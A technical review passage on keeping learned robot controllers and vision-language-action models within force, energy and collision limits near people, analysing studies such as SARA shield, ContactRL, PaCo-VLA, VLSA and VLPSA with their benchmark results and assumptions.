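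This approach requires the integrator to assess each envelope, and it restricts the robot more than necessary whenever the real situation is less hazardous than the one the envelope was approved for. The robot may also select the wrong envelope, or select the right one too late. If the learned policy that chooses the task also chooses the envelope, a single mistake, such as mistaking a knife for a spoon, affects both. The lower layer should therefore confirm the choice with its own sensors and fall back on the strictest envelope if it cannot.

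### Limits computed from perception

Thumm and colleagues compute the limit continuously from the positions of the person and the robot. Their controller, SARA shield, adds a braking manoeuvre to the end of each short planned step. It calculates everywhere the robot and each part of the person's body could reach during the step and the braking. If the robot could touch a body part, the controller checks whether the arm's energy would be below the limit for that part. The robot takes the step only if the whole sequence passes the check. Otherwise it performs the last braking manoeuvre that passed. This solves the timing problem, because the robot takes only steps from which it can slow down in time.

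The controller also checks whether an object or another part of the robot could trap the person. It rules out trapping if the gap is wider than the body part, or if the arm is moving away from the surface. When several body parts could be trapped together, such as two hands on a table, it adds their widths and applies the lowest of their limits.

To compare the policies, Thumm and colleagues recorded six people doing five tasks, such as stacking blocks, beside a stationary robot. They then simulated how far the robot would have moved along its path under each policy, as a percentage of the distance it would have covered without a safety controller. The table shows the results for a blunt tool.

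| Policy | Rule | Distance covered |
|---|---|---|
| One fixed limit | Never exceed 0.25 m/s | 38.5% |
| Switching by zone | Stop if a person is within 1.17 m of the robot's base | 6.8% |
| Switching by zone | Slow to 0.25 m/s if a person is within 0.73 m | 64.5% |
| Perception | Stop just before contact becomes possible | 59.2% |
| Perception | SARA shield, treating every contact as clamped | 82.3% |
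| Perception | SARA shield | 92.6% |

The two rules that rely on 0.25 m/s are not safe for sharp tools, because at that speed the Panda would carry almost nine times the energy limit for an edge on a trapped hand. In a test on a real Schunk arm with people working beside it, SARA shield covered 93.7 percent of the distance, compared with 55.9 percent for the controller that stops before contact. In separate collision tests with measuring devices, contact forces and energies stayed within the team's limits.

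Some of those limits are too high, however. Thumm and colleagues allow 0.11 joules for the face, which is the standard's energy limit. By their conversion formula, this corresponds to a force of about 128 newtons on a trapped face, roughly twice the standard's force limit of 65 newtons.

The guarantee also holds only if the sensors locate the person with a known maximum error and delay, the person moves no faster than 1.6 m/s, and the person doesn't actively move into a harmful contact. The map of the surroundings must also include everything that could trap somebody. If someone leaves a toolbox on the table and the map doesn't show it, the controller may classify a trapped hand as free. For a sharp edge, it would then allow 0.375 joules instead of 0.02, almost 19 times the correct limit.

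SARA shield tracks the person but does not recognise what the arm is holding. The designer enters the tool's shape beforehand, and the team set it to a sharp edge for the real-world test. If the robot puts down a spoon and picks up a knife on its own, something has to update that setting, or the limit for a trapped hand stays at 0.49 joules, about 25 times what it should be.

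## Keeping learned controllers within force and energy limits

When a learned policy controls the arm, nobody can check its movements beforehand. Thumm and colleagues built SARA shield partly for such robots, and it runs the same energy check on whatever the policy proposes. But the shield has to track the person's body, and it leaves sustained pressing to a separate controller. Most research on learned contact tasks instead limits the robot's own force, stiffness or energy. Engineers can apply these limits during training, during operation, or both.

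### Limits that the policy learns

In *reinforcement learning*, a program tries actions, usually in simulation, and adjusts its policy to increase a numerical reward. An engineer can teach it a force limit by deducting reward for hard contact. *ContactRL* did this for a small UR3e arm that takes objects such as screws from a person's open palm. When the arm was rewarded only for reaching the object, it pressed on the hand with more than 50 newtons in 52 percent of simulated runs. A reward for gentle contact lowered this to 13 percent. The final version also rewarded smooth movement and small steps near the hand, and exceeded 50 newtons in 0.2 percent of runs.

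Behavior that a policy learns this way may not hold in conditions that the simulation left out. ContactRL simulated the hand as a flat plate weighing half a kilogram. When ContactRL added random variation to the policy's actions to imitate real conditions, the policy alone could not guarantee safe contact.

*GentleHumanoid* (Lu, Feng and colleagues, 2025) made the force limit an input to the policy, so an operator can change it between tasks without retraining. During training, the limit changed every five seconds to a value between 5 and 15 newtons while simulated springs pushed and pulled on the robot's shoulders, elbows and hands. The reward function favored moving as a soft spring would and penalized force only when it exceeded the limit by more than 10 newtons. On a real Unitree G1 humanoid, forces occasionally overshot the limit by 1 to 3 newtons.

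*VLM-Guided Contact Retargeting and Generative Partner Modeling for Humanoid-Human Interaction* (2026) similarly relies on training. A teacher policy earns reward for keeping contact forces with a simulated partner within a comfortable range. The policy that runs on the robot then learns to copy the teacher's actions.

According to the survey *Safe Learning for Contact-Rich Robot Tasks* (2025), a robot that touches a person has to keep its force within the person's limits and stay stable when the person's movements and stiffness change. A force penalty addresses only the first requirement, so some researchers add energy limits.

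### Energy budgets and power limits

In *Passivity-Centric Safe Reinforcement Learning for Contact-Rich Robotic Tasks*, Zhang, Solak and colleagues (2025) compared applying limits during training, during use and during both. Their Franka Panda arm had to find its way out of a maze by touch. Each action moved the target by up to 3 centimetres along two axes and set two stiffnesses between 300 and 1,000 newtons per metre. A second network estimated the risk of breaking a limit, and a recovery policy took over when the risk was high.

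All the policies trained with a force limit of 40 newtons. Some also had an energy budget of 4 to 10 joules, which the virtual spring used up as it drove the arm. Others had both a budget and a limit of 0.3 to 0.7 watts on how fast the spring could use it. Breaking any limit ended the training run.

On average over ten repetitions of the training, smaller energy budgets led to fewer force violations, and adding a power limit eliminated them. But the energy limits ended many runs early, so the policies had less time to explore and generally learned more slowly. The table shows how four trained policies performed in 300 simulated runs each, under the limits they had trained with.

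| Limits in training | Runs completed | Force violations | Budget violations |
|---|---|---|---|
| Force only | 100% | 0 | not checked |
| Force and 8 J | 99.3% | 2 | 0 |
| Force and 4 J | 91.3% | 0 | 26 |
| Force, 8 J and 0.7 W | 62% | 0 | 7 |

The force-only policy looks best here because nobody checked its energy use. When the team tested all four policies against the same energy budget of 6 joules and power limit of 0.5 watts, the force-only policy consistently exceeded the power limit. The team then added a filter that scales down motor torques when the spring draws too much power and stops the stiffness from rising when the budget runs out. With the filter, no policy broke an energy limit, and success rates rose.

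Training still affected the results with the filter in place. The force-only policy used up its budget fastest, while the 8-joule policy used less energy and finished slightly sooner on average. *Toward Trustworthy Physical AI for Human Interaction* gives a more general reason to apply limits both in training and in the filter: a filter that has to correct a policy repeatedly may intervene abruptly, hurt performance or fail to find a safe command.

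The filter's 6-joule budget is about 94 times the energy the Panda is allowed to carry into a free collision with a face, so the filter does not make the arm safe near one. It also scales down the damper's torque along with the spring's, which weakens the arm's braking when energy is flowing fastest.

On the real arm, the three policies trained with energy limits completed all nine of their runs. The force-only policy failed one of its three runs because it pressed too hard at a turn. According to the paper, the filter kept this policy passive, but a caption labels the failed run non-passive. If the filter was working, the arm exceeded its force limit while passive. Three runs per policy are too few for a reliable comparison.

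### Should the filter be on during training?

Zhang, Solak and colleagues switched the filter off during training. They argue that an active filter would have corrected wasteful actions before they had any effect, so the policy would not have learned to avoid them. It would also have made the same action produce different results depending on how much energy was left.

Their own policies have that second problem in use because they do not receive the remaining budget as an input, so they cannot predict when the filter will intervene. Leaving the budget out kept the policy's inputs simple, but it also means the policy first encounters the filter's corrections during deployment.

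Training with an energy tank in place protects the robot and its surroundings while it learns. Zanella and colleagues describe a reinforcement-learning agent that trained this way and learned to complete its task with the energy available. The tank's initial charge set the energy limit during both learning and use. This matters most when a robot learns on real hardware, where a mistake in training can hurt somebody.

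### Scaling down the command

Huang, Gong and colleagues (2025), in *Contact-Safe Reinforcement Learning with ProMP Reparameterization and Energy Awareness*, also kept the tank on at both stages. Their controller multiplies each command by a factor $\gamma$. For one direction of motion, the largest factor it allows is

$$\gamma=\min\left(1,\ \frac{P_{\max}}{p},\ \frac{E}{p\,\Delta t}\right),\qquad p=|fv|$$

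where $f$ is the commanded force, $v$ the arm's velocity, $P_{\max}$ the power limit, $E$ the energy left in the tank and $\Delta t$ the length of a control step, here 10 milliseconds. After each step, the tank loses $\gamma p\,\Delta t$.

Suppose the power limit is 1 watt and the policy commands 20 newtons at 0.2 m/s, which is 4 watts. The scaling factor is 0.25, so the arm pushes with 5 newtons. If the energy tank holds only 0.005 joules, it can supply 0.5 watts over the next 10-millisecond step, so the force drops to 2.5 newtons.

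The formula uses the size of the power but not its direction, so a command to brake with 20 newtons at the same speed would also shrink to 5 newtons, and an empty tank would remove the braking force. Like other power limits, the formula does not limit the force of an arm that presses without moving.

Huang and colleagues tested the tank with two kinds of policy. One plans a whole smooth trajectory and then adjusts it, and the other chooses a new velocity at every step. They trained both to push a box in simulation, with and without the tank.

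| | With tank | Without tank |
|---|---|---|
| Smooth trajectory | Fast, steady learning and the lowest power peaks | Fast learning with occasional setbacks |
| Step by step | Slower learning with more variation | Least stable |

They then trained both policies in straight simulated corridors and tested them in a real maze with bends and bumps. The smooth-trajectory policy succeeded in 89 percent of trials and the step-by-step policy in 60 percent. Both used the tank, so the difference reflects the smoother trajectories rather than the energy limit. The 95th percentile of contact force was also lower with smooth trajectories, at 8.5 newtons versus 11.2.

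Even with smooth trajectories, power exceeded its limit 2.3 percent of the time, or almost half a second in a 20-second run. One likely reason is that the formula uses the force the controller commands, while the overload figure uses the force at the robot's wrist, which friction and bumps in the maze can change within a step.

### Soften or stiffen against resistance?

The policies above either set the stiffness themselves or leave it constant, but many VLA models only output positions. *CompliantVLA-adaptor* (Zhang, Huang and colleagues, 2026) uses a separate vision-language model to estimate how stiff the arm should be from the scene, about once a second. A loop running 1,000 times a second then multiplies this stiffness by a factor between 0.2 and 1, lowering the factor when the measured force is too high.

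In eight simulated tasks with a force limit of 30 newtons, the average success rate rose from 9.86 to 17.29 percent. A trial failed if the force exceeded the limit in three consecutive readings. The system does not track energy, so nothing limits the energy added when the stiffness rises again while the arm is off target.

Cufino, Mariniello and colleagues (2026), in *Intent-guided Adaptive Stiffening for Visuomotor Policies under Unknown Resistance*, instead stiffen the arm when it meets resistance. They study jobs such as unscrewing a tight cap, where a soft arm may be too weak. Their layer sits beneath a visuomotor policy, which turns camera images and joint readings into movements, and needs neither retraining nor a force sensor. It averages the policy's next few commands to find the intended direction. If the arm moves at less than a quarter of the commanded speed for 0.4 seconds, the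 layer starts to stiffen it in that direction only. It holds the stiffness once the arm moves again and releases it when the policy stops commanding motion in that direction.

A Franka arm unscrewed bottle caps and pushed a metal nut along a groove at six levels of resistance, two of which were not in the policy's training data. The layer raised the success rate from 52 to 90 percent over 60 trials. At the two new levels, the arm succeeded in 16 of 20 trials with the layer and in none with the ordinary controller. At the highest resistance in the pushing task, the arm's peak force perpendicular to the direction of travel was 18.3 newtons, compared with 47.5 newtons for an arm that was stiff in every direction.

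An energy tank supplies the energy for the extra stiffness, and Cufino and colleagues prove that the layer adds no net energy. For the proof, they assume an exact model of the arm, a passive underlying controller and a target that stays still during contact. In practice the policy keeps moving the target, so they keep it within 5 centimetres of the arm.

The tank never intervened in the trials. In the pushing task, raising the extra stiffness from zero to its maximum of 2,000 newtons per metre at the full 5 centimetres would take 2.5 joules from the tank, which started with 2.9 joules above its floor, so the tank could not have stopped even the largest first increase. That increase alone would store about 39 times the Panda's energy limit for a free collision with a face.

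A robot arm may be blocked by a tight cap, which calls for more force, or by somebody's wrist, which calls for yielding. In the pushing task, if a person's head blocked the arm 5 centimetres short of its target, the added force could grow by about 13 newtons per second and pass the 65-newton limit for the face within five seconds. Cufino and colleagues say that their layer is unsuitable where the robot may meet unexpected obstacles, and suggest that a higher-level program decide whether a task calls for force or compliance. Whether contact is safe would then depend on that program.

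### PaCo-VLA's fixed layer

*PaCo-VLA* (Cao, Li and You, 2026) lets a VLA model choose the compliance but puts a fixed layer between the model and the arm. The model is an unmodified OpenVLA with 7 billion parameters. A small added network, trained on 30 demonstrations, turns OpenVLA's internal signals into proposals. Each proposal includes the target object, the stage of the task, and a virtual mass, damping and stiffness for each of six axes.

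The layer runs 250 times a second. It first rejects proposals that are more than 0.3 seconds old, contain invalid numbers or don't fit the current task. When it rejects one, it pauses the task and uses cautious settings with lower stiffness and more damping. It then clips the settings to fixed ranges, such as 0.1 to 10 kilograms for mass and 0 to 2,000 newtons per metre for stiffness.

Next, the layer checks the damping. Raising the virtual mass while the arm moves adds energy, so each axis has to satisfy

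$$2D-\frac{M-M_{\text{prev}}}{\Delta t}\ge 4$$

where $D$ is the damping and $M_{\text{prev}}$ the mass in the previous step. If the model asks for an extra kilogram within one 4-millisecond step, the damping has to be at least 127 newton-seconds per metre. The layer raises the damping as far as its range allows, and if that is not enough, it reduces the increase in mass.

An energy tank then pays for increases in mass and stiffness. For one axis, the cost is

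$$A=\tfrac12\,\Delta M\,\bar{v}^2+\tfrac12\,\Delta K\,\bar{x}^2$$

where $\bar{v}$ and $\bar{x}$ are the largest speed and displacement that the designer expects, and decreases count as zero. The layer applies only a fraction $\beta$ of the requested change:

$$\beta=\min\left(1,\ \frac{E-E_{\min}}{1.2\,A}\right)$$

For a rise in stiffness from 200 to 1,000 newtons per metre with an expected displacement of 5 centimetres, $A$ is 1 joule and the tank loses 1.2 joules. This loss depends on the expected displacement, so it occurs even if a person is holding the arm still. In the maze experiments, raising the stiffness while the arm was held still drew no energy from the tank.

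The layer also monitors force and torque. It cuts the robot's speed to 40 percent if the lateral force exceeds 15 newtons, and stops the robot at 25 newtons. Sudden impacts and long pushes can also trigger the layer.

### The theorem and its assumptions

Cao and colleagues prove that, whatever the model proposes, the settings stay in range, the damping condition holds and the tank stays between its floor and ceiling until the layer stops the robot. They also prove a form of passivity. If $S_k$ is the energy at step $k$ in the virtual mass, the virtual spring and the tank together, then for one axis

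$$S_k-S_{k-1}\le F_k v_k\,\Delta t+\varepsilon_k$$

where $F_k v_k\,\Delta t$ is the work done on the arm from outside and $\varepsilon_k$ is a numerical error.

The proof adds up the changes in stored energy. While the settings stay constant, the stored energy grows by at most the outside work minus the energy lost to damping, plus the numerical error. When the settings change, it grows by at most $\beta A$. The tank gains at most the energy lost to damping and loses at least $\beta A$, so the damping and $\beta A$ terms cancel in the bound on the total energy. The calculation doesn't depend on where the settings come from.

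However, the proof assumes, among other things, that the arm stays within the expected displacement and speed, and a person touching the robot could violate that assumption. If the designer expects a displacement of 5 centimetres and somebody pushes the arm 10 centimetres, the increase in stiffness adds 4 joules to the spring, but the energy in the tank still falls by only 1.2 joules.

The proof also assumes that the arm meets the energy inequality whenever its settings are constant. A target that jumps breaks this assumption, because it stretches the spring without any outside work. Even if the target moves smoothly, $v_k$ is the velocity relative to it, so the theorem leaves out the energy added by the target's motion. The VLA model names the target object and the stage of the task, which determine where the arm goes. The theorem therefore holds for any compliance settings the model proposes,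 but not for every goal it sets. Wan and colleagues' proof for safety gates required that the upper layer have no other route to the motors, but here the model has one through its choice of target.

Small numerical errors can also accumulate. At 250 steps a second, an error of 0.00001 joules per step could add up to 0.15 joules in a minute, more than twice the Panda's limit for a free collision with a face.

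The theorem uses the virtual mass, which can be as low as 0.1 kilograms, rather than the arm's real mass. The energy tank also starts 9.5 joules above its minimum, which is far too much to protect a person's face.

### What PaCo-VLA achieved

Cao and colleagues first generated 1,000 adversarial sets of compliance settings. Without the layer's corrections, 50.5 percent of the sets broke the damping condition, and none did once the corrections were applied. The layer enforces this condition directly, so the test mainly confirms that the software works as designed. It did not measure force or total energy.

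Each of six controllers ran 192 trials in a simulated connector task. A trial counted as within limits if it never exceeded the force or torque limits and never violated passivity.

| Controller | Task completed | Within limits |
|---|---|---|
| Fixed admittance | 0% | 97.9% |
| Rule-based admittance | 25.5% | 100% |
| Passivity observer | 25.0% | 99.0% |
| Energy tank | 26.0% | 99.5% |
| Force scheduling | 0% | 95.8% |
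| PaCo-VLA | 31.8% | 95.3% |

PaCo-VLA completed the task most often but also broke the limits most often, in nine trials. No controller violated passivity, so all nine must have involved too much force or torque.

Another simulated study tested whether the robot used the images and instructions it received. The robot completed 141 of 144 trials with live images and instructions. It completed none when the team masked the image, shuffled the words or named the wrong object, but it still stayed within its limits. In a wiping task, the robot chose the right target and wiping style in 140 of 144 trials, compared with 9 for a version that received only compliance settings.

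Using the VLA for proposals also worked better than letting it control the arm directly. In 1,200 simulated trials, OpenVLA's own actions completed the task 0.75 percent of the time with a safety projection and never without one. PaCo-VLA, using the same model, completed it 24.1 percent of the time. In a smaller comparison, PaCo-VLA succeeded 73.6 percent of the time, while π0.5, another VLA model, succeeded 26.4 percent of the time.

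On a real AUBO-i5 arm, PaCo-VLA inserted a connector in 27 of 30 trials, compared with 18 for an energy-tank controller and 11 for a version of the layer without the VLA's task information. PaCo-VLA's final sideways error averaged 0.18 millimetres, compared with about 0.62 for the others. It also plugged in an electric-car charger in 17 of 30 trials, while π0.5 succeeded in 4.

The 90 connector trials show that the VLA's information improved insertion, but they do not show that PaCo-VLA was safer, because no trial exceeded the force thresholds. PaCo-VLA had no violations in 30 trials, but its true violation rate could be as high as about 10 percent.

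### Does the guarantee depend on the proposal?

Random proposals directly test the claim that the layer's guarantee does not depend on the model. In the study with live images and instructions, every trial stayed within its limits. When Cao and colleagues replaced the model's proposals with random ones, keeping the tasks and the layer the same, only 79.2 percent of the 144 trials did, and the other 30 broke a limit.

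The published figure for random proposals combines force, torque and passivity, so readers cannot tell which limit was violated. Force or torque is the most likely cause, because the layer enforces the damping condition for every proposal, and force or torque also caused PaCo-VLA's nine failures in the connector task.

The guarantee that carried over is the theorem's, which covers settings in range, enough damping and a tank that supplies the energy for each increase. The force limit did not carry over, because it depends on a monitor that responds to measured force. At the highest permitted stiffness, the spring reaches the 25-newton stopping threshold when the arm is only 1.25 centimetres from its target. In a collision, a force rising at 6,000 newtons per second, the layer's threshold for an impact, reaches 25 newtons in about 4 milliseconds, which is one control step.

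The results for OpenVLA's direct actions support the same conclusion. The safety projection raised the share of trials that stayed within limits from 73.1 to 82.7 percent, but more than one in six still broke a limit.

*Toward Trustworthy Physical AI for Human Interaction* recommends using passive, compliant control as a robot's normal behaviour and adding explicit limits on contact force where necessary. PaCo-VLA could add such a limit by capping the distance between the arm and its target, as Cufino and colleagues do. At a stiffness of 2,000 newtons per metre, a cap of 3.25 centimetres would limit the spring's steady pull to 65 newtons, whatever the model proposed. Controlling impact forces would still require a speed limit based on the arm's real mass.

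### Which of these robots touched people

The experiments with energy budgets, command scaling, adaptive stiffening, CompliantVLA-adaptor and PaCo-VLA all involved contact with objects such as mazes, boxes and connectors, but not with people.

An experimenter with a force gauge needed about 10 newtons to move the wrist of Lu and colleagues' humanoid when the limit was 10, compared with 51 for a policy trained to withstand strong pushes. The robot also hugged a mannequin fitted with pressure sensors and kept its force bounded even when the mannequin stood in the wrong place. It then hugged participants of different heights and builds. The team describes these hugs as comfortable but gives no force measurements for them. The limit applies separately to each shoulder, elbow and hand, so the total force of a hug could exceed it.

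*ContactRL* measured force on people as its arm took five kinds of object from the palms of 12 participants in 360 handovers. The normal force stayed below 10 newtons throughout, and below 7 newtons in 95 percent of trials. The participants were told to be cautious, and some moved their hands slightly to help the gripper. In a separate test, the gripper came within a centimetre of its target only half the time.

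The arm used limits during training and an energy filter during operation, but the filter cannot explain such low forces. It allows 0.30 joules, which corresponds to a speed of 0.80 m/s at the assumed mass of 0.93 kilograms. An impact at that speed would peak at about 125 newtons in the two-mass collision model, using the simulation's half-kilogram hand and the standard's tissue stiffness for a hand. The gentle contact must have come mainly from the learned policy and the participants' care. To guarantee that forces stay within ContactRL's 50-newton target under the same assumptions, the filter would have to limit the arm to about 0.05 joules, or 0.32 m/s.

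## Adding collision filters to robots run by foundation models

PaCo-VLA's fixed layer limits how hard an arm presses, but the VLA model still determines where the arm goes. An arm reaching for the sugar can hit a glass or somebody's hand with its forearm on the way. Since late 2025, several groups have put collision filters beneath VLA models to prevent this. These filters use the barrier condition described earlier, but they must first use sensor data to identify what the arm should avoid.

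### Commands in chunks

A VLA model outputs actions in *chunks*, which are short lists of future commands. Each command usually sets how far the gripper should move and turn, and whether it should open or close. A lower-level controller works out the joint movements needed to carry out the command. The robot executes each chunk, or part of it, before using the model's next output.

Agarwal (2026), in *Multi-Link Safety Filtering for VLA Policies Around Moving Hazards*, timed π0.5 on a laptop processor. One call to the model took 343 milliseconds, or 177 after some trimming, and returned ten commands, which the robot executes in half a second at 20 per second. If a new instruction arrives just after a call has started, that call doesn't take it into account. The robot waits for the call to finish, executes the ten commands it returns and then waits for another call, so the new instruction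 takes effect only after 0.85 to 1.2 seconds. During the half second of motion, an arm travelling at 0.25 m/s covers 12.5 centimetres, and a hand moving at 1.6 m/s covers 80 centimetres.

Software can discard the old action chunk when the instruction changes, but the *DeRail* experiments did this and the models still tended to continue the old movement. Discarding the chunk also doesn't help when a hand reaches in unannounced, because the model receives new images only at the next call.

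A filter sits between the model and the robot's controller and checks each command just before the robot executes it. Wilkinson, Fourney and colleagues (2026), in *VLPSA*, instead join each chunk of commands into a continuous path, which their filter follows at a faster rate. They argue that filtering commands one by one lets errors build up until the arm no longer follows the model's plan.

### One obstacle, found once

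*VLSA* (Hu, Liu and colleagues, 2025) presents one of the first of these filters. At the start of a task, a vision-language model takes the instruction and a camera image and identifies the one object most likely to be in the way, such as a red milk carton. A detector finds the object in the image, and depth cameras map it as a cloud of points. Software then fits the smallest ellipsoid around those points, and a second ellipsoid encloses the gripper.

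The barrier function measures the gap between the two ellipsoids. Park, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Your Model Already Knows*, write a similar function as

$$h=n\cdot(c_R-c_O)-s_R-s_O$$

where $n$ is a direction pointing from the obstacle to the gripper, $c_R$ and $c_O$ are the centres of the gripper's and the obstacle's ellipsoids, and $s_R$ and $s_O$ are the distances that the two ellipsoids extend from their centres along $n$. For two spheres, $h$ is the distance between the centres minus both radii. If the gripper's sphere has a radius of 11 centimetres, the obstacle's has a radius of 5, and the centres are 25 centimetres apart, the gap is 9 centimetres. At VLSA's barrier gain of 10 per second, the gripper may close that gap at up to 0.9 m/s. With 1 centimetre left, the limit is 0.1 m/s.

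Hu and colleagues prove that the gripper will never hit the obstacle if the software identifies the right object and each ellipsoid encloses everything it represents. Their software may break the second condition, because it discards the farthest fifth of the points to remove stray readings. The causes they list for the remaining collisions include this kind of trimming, misidentified obstacles, and contact by unguarded parts of the arm.

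The filter's optimization takes 0.356 milliseconds per step, but the vision-language model is too slow to run at every step. The obstacle's ellipsoid therefore stays where the obstacle was at the start.

### Obstacles that move

Park and colleagues track every movable object and fit an ellipsoid to each. Their filter uses the VLA model itself to identify which object the robot is supposed to touch. Such models contain many *attention heads*, components that weight parts of the image by their relevance. In π0.5, one head reliably pointed to the object the arm was about to approach. The filter reads this head at every step and avoids every object except that one. If no object clearly stands out, the filter treats them all as obstacles.

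Reading the attention head takes less than a millisecond, but the whole filter takes 49 milliseconds per step, just under the 50 available at 20 steps a second. The filter also depends partly on the model, so if the model reaches for the wrong object, the filter is likely to exempt that object too. Wan and colleagues' proof for safety gates ruled out this kind of dependence on new information from the upper layer.

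Agarwal keeps VLSA's method of finding one obstacle but guards more of the arm, using five ellipsoids to cover the gripper, wrist and forearm and leaving the elbow and upper arm unguarded. Four times a second, software measures how far the obstacle has shifted in the camera image and moves the obstacle's ellipsoid to match. The obstacles in Agarwal's simulations moved at 5 centimetres per second, or 1.25 centimetres between updates, whereas a hand moving at 1.6 metres per second would travel 40 centimetres.

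When no safe command can be found, Park and colleagues' filter stops the arm, while Agarwal's executes the model's original command and logs the event. Stopping is the better default near people, although a person's moving hand can still hit a stationary arm.

### A map of the whole workspace

Wilkinson and colleagues don't identify individual obstacles. On the real robot, two laser scanners and two stereo cameras build a map that marks each small cube of space as occupied or free. Software then finds a barrier function for the whole space by solving Poisson's equation:

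$$\frac{\partial^2 h}{\partial x^2}+\frac{\partial^2 h}{\partial y^2}+\frac{\partial^2 h}{\partial z^2}=f,\qquad f<0$$

with $h=0$ on every obstacle's surface. The solution is smooth and positive wherever space is free. In one dimension, with walls at 0 and $L$ and $f=-2$, it is $h=x(L-x)$, which is zero at both walls and largest halfway between them.

The filter enforces the barrier condition at several hundred points on the arm's surface. It enlarges the obstacles by the spacing between these points, so the surface between the points is also safe. When the gripper picks something up, the software adds points around the object, which protects the surroundings from a long tool or a full mug too.

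A map with 1-centimetre cubes throughout would take 262 milliseconds to process. Using 1-centimetre cubes only around the task and 3-centimetre cubes elsewhere reduces this to 8.5 milliseconds. On the real robot, the model produces a chunk 10 times a second, the barrier function updates 40 times a second and the filter runs 150 times a second. A hand moving at 1.6 m/s travels 4 centimetres between barrier function updates.

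The map could miss a person's hand in two places. The software clears the area around the target object from the map so that the gripper can touch the object, and this could also remove a hand in that area. It also ignores readings within a few centimetres of the arm, so that the arm doesn't try to avoid itself, which could hide a hand already touching the arm.

If a person tried to correct the arm by pushing it, the arm would back away, because the filter treats an approaching hand as an obstacle. For a robot that people are meant to touch, the filter therefore needs a signal for when contact is intended. The robot also needs limits on contact force and energy beneath the filter, because none of these four filters provides them.

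### Results in simulation

All four groups tested their filters on SafeLIBERO, a benchmark that Hu and colleagues made by adding obstacles to 16 simulated tasks for a Franka arm. Each group's baseline is π0.5 without a filter.

| Filter | Obstacles | Collisions without filter | Collisions with filter | Success without filter | Success with filter |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| VLSA | Still | 82.9% | 31.1% | 57.8% | 67.5% |
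| Attention-guided | Still | 82.3% | 27.4% | 56.4% | 69.3% |
| Attention-guided | Moving | 76.3% | 26.9% | 69.4% | 69.1% |
| Multi-link | Still | 83.4% | 27.0% | 60.0% | 60.3% |
| Multi-link | Mostly moving | 65.6% | 27.3% | 62.9% | 61.4% |
| VLPSA | Still | 76.9% | 8.8% | 49.1% | 55.5% |

The groups counted collisions differently, so small differences between rows mean little. Agarwal counted any trial in which the obstacle shifted by more than a millimetre, whether or not the arm touched it. If only trials with recorded contact are counted, the filter reduced the collision rate in the mostly moving tests from 53.9 to 13.2 percent.

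VLSA's result has held up well. Agarwal measured a collision rate of 30.8 percent for it with still obstacles, and Wilkinson and colleagues measured 27.0 percent after telling the filter which object to avoid. In Wilkinson's comparison, VLPSA had a third as many collisions as VLSA but completed fewer tasks, 55.5 percent versus 68.1. The two completed about the same share of tasks without a collision, 52.1 and 54.4 percent. Much of VLPSA's reduction in collisions came from protecting the held object. Without that protection, its collision rate rose to 23.3 percent.

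For moving obstacles, Park and colleagues compared their filter with one that was given the obstacle's exact starting position but never updated it. With the outdated filter, collisions still occurred in 70.8 percent of trials, hardly better than with no filter.

Better sensing would not eliminate the remaining collisions. In one of Agarwal's moving-obstacle tests, the filter's collision rate was 22.4 percent with camera estimates and still 18.4 percent with the obstacle's exact shape and motion. This is probably partly because the filter can only approximate how the forearm moves when the gripper receives a command, since the joint controller determines that motion.

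*Neuro-Symbolic Safety Guidance for Vision-Language-Action Models via Constrained Flow Matching* (English, Zheng and Ewetz, 2026) builds the constraint into the model's action generation instead of correcting finished commands. Models such as π0.5 produce a chunk of actions by refining it repeatedly, so the method can apply the constraint before the chunk is complete. On one group of SafeLIBERO tasks, the method avoided collisions in 84 percent of trials, compared with 75 percent for VLSA, and completed 86 percent of tasks, compared with 80 percent. But its trials averaged 306 steps, more than the 300-step maximum in Hu and colleagues' tests, so the extra time may explain some of the higher success rate.

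### Results on real arms

There is much less evidence from hardware. Agarwal ran 16 trials with the filter and 16 without it on an SO-101, a small tabletop arm, while somebody carried a bottle or box across its path. The arm touched the object in 3 trials with the filter and 11 without it. It completed the task in 11 trials with the filter and 13 without it. With so few trials, the true contact rate with the filter could be anywhere from about 4 to 46 percent.

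Wilkinson and colleagues trained π0.5 to put a banana in a bowl, using 430 demonstrations without obstacles. With the filter, a Franka arm did this in a cluttered scene without hitting anything. In another continuous run, it completed the task twice while a person and a ball repeatedly entered its workspace. Hu and colleagues also demonstrated VLSA on a Franka arm. Neither group reported collision rates for these demonstrations, and Park and colleagues tested only in simulation.

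### When filtering leads the model astray

An arm can avoid an obstacle and then fail its task. Hu and colleagues' filter steered the arm to heights that rarely appeared in the model's training data, and the model then behaved erratically and couldn't guide the arm back to the goal. In Agarwal's tests with still obstacles, the arm avoided the obstacle but failed the task in 1.5 percent of trials. Guarding the gripper, wrist and forearm raised that share to 21.9 percent. A person who pushes the arm aside could cause the same problem.

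Huang, Chang and colleagues (2026), in *Intervention-Robust VLA*, address this through training. They had a real Franka arm put a sponge in a basket and close a drawer, with an obstacle always blocking the direct path. They fine-tuned two models, π0.5 and GR00T N1.5, using three alternative training sets with 200 demonstrations per task. In the ordinary set, every demonstration took the direct path. The other two sets each combined 50 direct demonstrations with 150 varied ones. In one, the varied demonstrations followed curved or sideways paths with nothing in the way. In the other, they went over or around an obstacle.

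The table shows how often the robot completed the task without a collision in 20 trials. All filtered runs used a filter modelled on VLSA.

| Training paths | Filter | π0.5, sponge | π0.5, drawer | GR00T, sponge | GR00T, drawer |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Direct | No | 0% | 0% | 0% | 0% |
| Direct | Yes | 5% | 5% | 40% | 40% |
| Varied, unobstructed | Yes | 65% | 75% | 75% | 70% |
| Around obstacles | Yes | 75% | 90% | 75% | 90% |

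Without a filter, π0.5 completed 30 percent of the sponge trials and 45 percent of the drawer trials, but it hit the obstacle every time. With the filter, it never hit the obstacle but almost never completed the task. Varied training restored most of the lost performance. None of the 240 filtered trials in the table had a collision, so a true collision rate above about 1.2 percent is unlikely for these two tasks.

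Huang and colleagues explain the improvement by comparing two distributions: the situations in the training data, and those the robot encounters with the filter on. They measure the difference between them on a scale from 0 to 2. If a fraction $\beta$ of the demonstrations is varied, then

$$d_{\text{mixed}}\le(1-\beta)\,d_{\text{direct}}+\beta\,d_{\text{varied}}$$

where each $d$ is the difference between one training set and the filtered robot's experience. With 150 varied demonstrations out of 200, $\beta$ is 0.75. If the direct demonstrations differ by 1.6 and the varied ones by 0.8, the mixture differs by at most 1.0.

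The inequality is sound, but it helps only if the varied demonstrations are closer to what the filtered robot encounters. Huang and colleagues assume this and do not measure it. The inequality also treats the robot's experience as fixed, although a retrained model would move the arm to different places. The experiments are better evidence that varied demonstrations help. Success rose as the training data included more ways around the obstacle, with the total number of demonstrations held constant. Replacing half the drawer demonstrations with obstacle-avoiding sponge demonstrations also raised π0.5's success rate on the drawer task from 5 to 65 percent.

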